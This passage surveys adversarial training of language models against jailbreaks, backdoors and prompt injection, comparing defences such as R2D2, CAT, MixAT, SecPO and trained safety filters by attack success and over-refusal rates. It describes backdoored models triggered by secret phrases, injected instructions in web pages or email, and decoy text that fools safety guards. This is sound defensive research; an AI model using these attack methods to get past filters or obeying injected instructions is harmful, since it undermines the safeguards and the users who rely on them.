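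It isn't clear how much attacking the hidden layers helped. On Llama 2, training against embedding attacks alone had already reduced the success rate of PAIR to 3.0% and of GCG to 1.9%, which left little to improve. The evidence on backdoors is more persuasive. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that behave harmfully when a secret phrase appears, and trained them to prefer harmless replies, without using the phrase in training. Ordinary training barely helped, and it strengthened one backdoor. Adding hidden-layer attacks made all five models much safer when the phrase appeared.

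The combined method took about nine times as many passes as refusal training alone. By the researchers' count, R2D2 took over 700 times as many passes as their method, but its measured processor time was only about 36 times as long.

Some methods reuse each attack for several weight updates. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version with 16 attack steps followed by four weight updates, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses eight steps and two updates. With four updates per attack, the last three train on perturbations computed against slightly older weights.

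### The same models under many attacks

A defence that stops one attack may fail against another. *MixAT* (2025) therefore counts a request as broken if any attack in a varied set succeeds. It also introduces a training method that paraphrases a harmful request persuasively, then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings using the model's current weights. The table gives percentages for Zephyr-7B. The second column shows the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered, and the others show attack success rates.

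| Training | Harmless requests answered | GCG | PAIR | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| R2D2 | 33.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 |
| CAT | 50.8 | 5.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 |
| Hidden layers | 93.2 | 45.0 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| Paraphrases only | 94.0 | 55.0 | 15.0 | 77.5 |
| MixAT | 74.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 |

Training on paraphrases or embedding attacks alone left at least 70% of requests open to some attack, so the two seem to cover different weaknesses. MixAT still made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests, and it made Llama 3 8B refuse 60%. The paper's claim that attack success stays above 50% for all earlier defences is slightly too harsh, because a published Llama 3 model with hidden-layer training scored 40%.

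The results for PAIR are the reverse of those from Xhonneux and colleagues, whose table gives 60% for R2D2 and 10% for CAT. The gaps are too large to be due to chance, even with small samples. Differences in the chat format or in the model that rewrites the requests could explain them, so a single success rate for PAIR is hard to interpret without those details.

Embedding attacks remain in use. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the attack unchanged and gives more weight in the loss to the examples that are hardest for the model.

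### Attackers that do not use gradients

Some recent methods are also called adversarial training but get their attacks from another model, a fixed list or a person. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defends AI agents against prompt injection, in which a web page or an email contains instructions that the user never gave. At each training step, a second language model proposes injected instructions, the latest version of the defended model responds, and a judge scores the result. After up to 240 attempts, the defended model trains on the strongest attack. The search depends on the defended model's current weights through its responses, but doesn't use its gradients.

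The model is trained to respond to the injected text as the original model responds to the clean text, a target similar to the one in virtual adversarial training. Against a model with 27 billion weights, the strongest test attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks within 800 attempts, compared with 78.8% against an earlier defence trained on fixed attack templates. Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss of usefulness on nine benchmarks. They also published their generated attacks, and training on this stored set cut attack success rates by factors of 2.5 to 22.5. Stored attacks were evidently far more useful here than for the linear classifier of census records.

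The classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs have mostly received this kind of training too. *DARWIN* (2026) trains an input filter against a separate attacker. The attacker disguises both harmful and harmless prompts, and stops as soon as the current filter makes a mistake. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) trains with a fixed list of attack types that append a harmless decoy so that the filter judges the decoy instead of the original text. On attack types left out of training, the share of attacks that got through fell from 75.0% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. The share of harmless text containing a decoy that the filter flagged rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. The held-out types belong to the same family of tricks as the ones used in training, so the result doesn't show how well the filter would resist an attack computed from its new weights.
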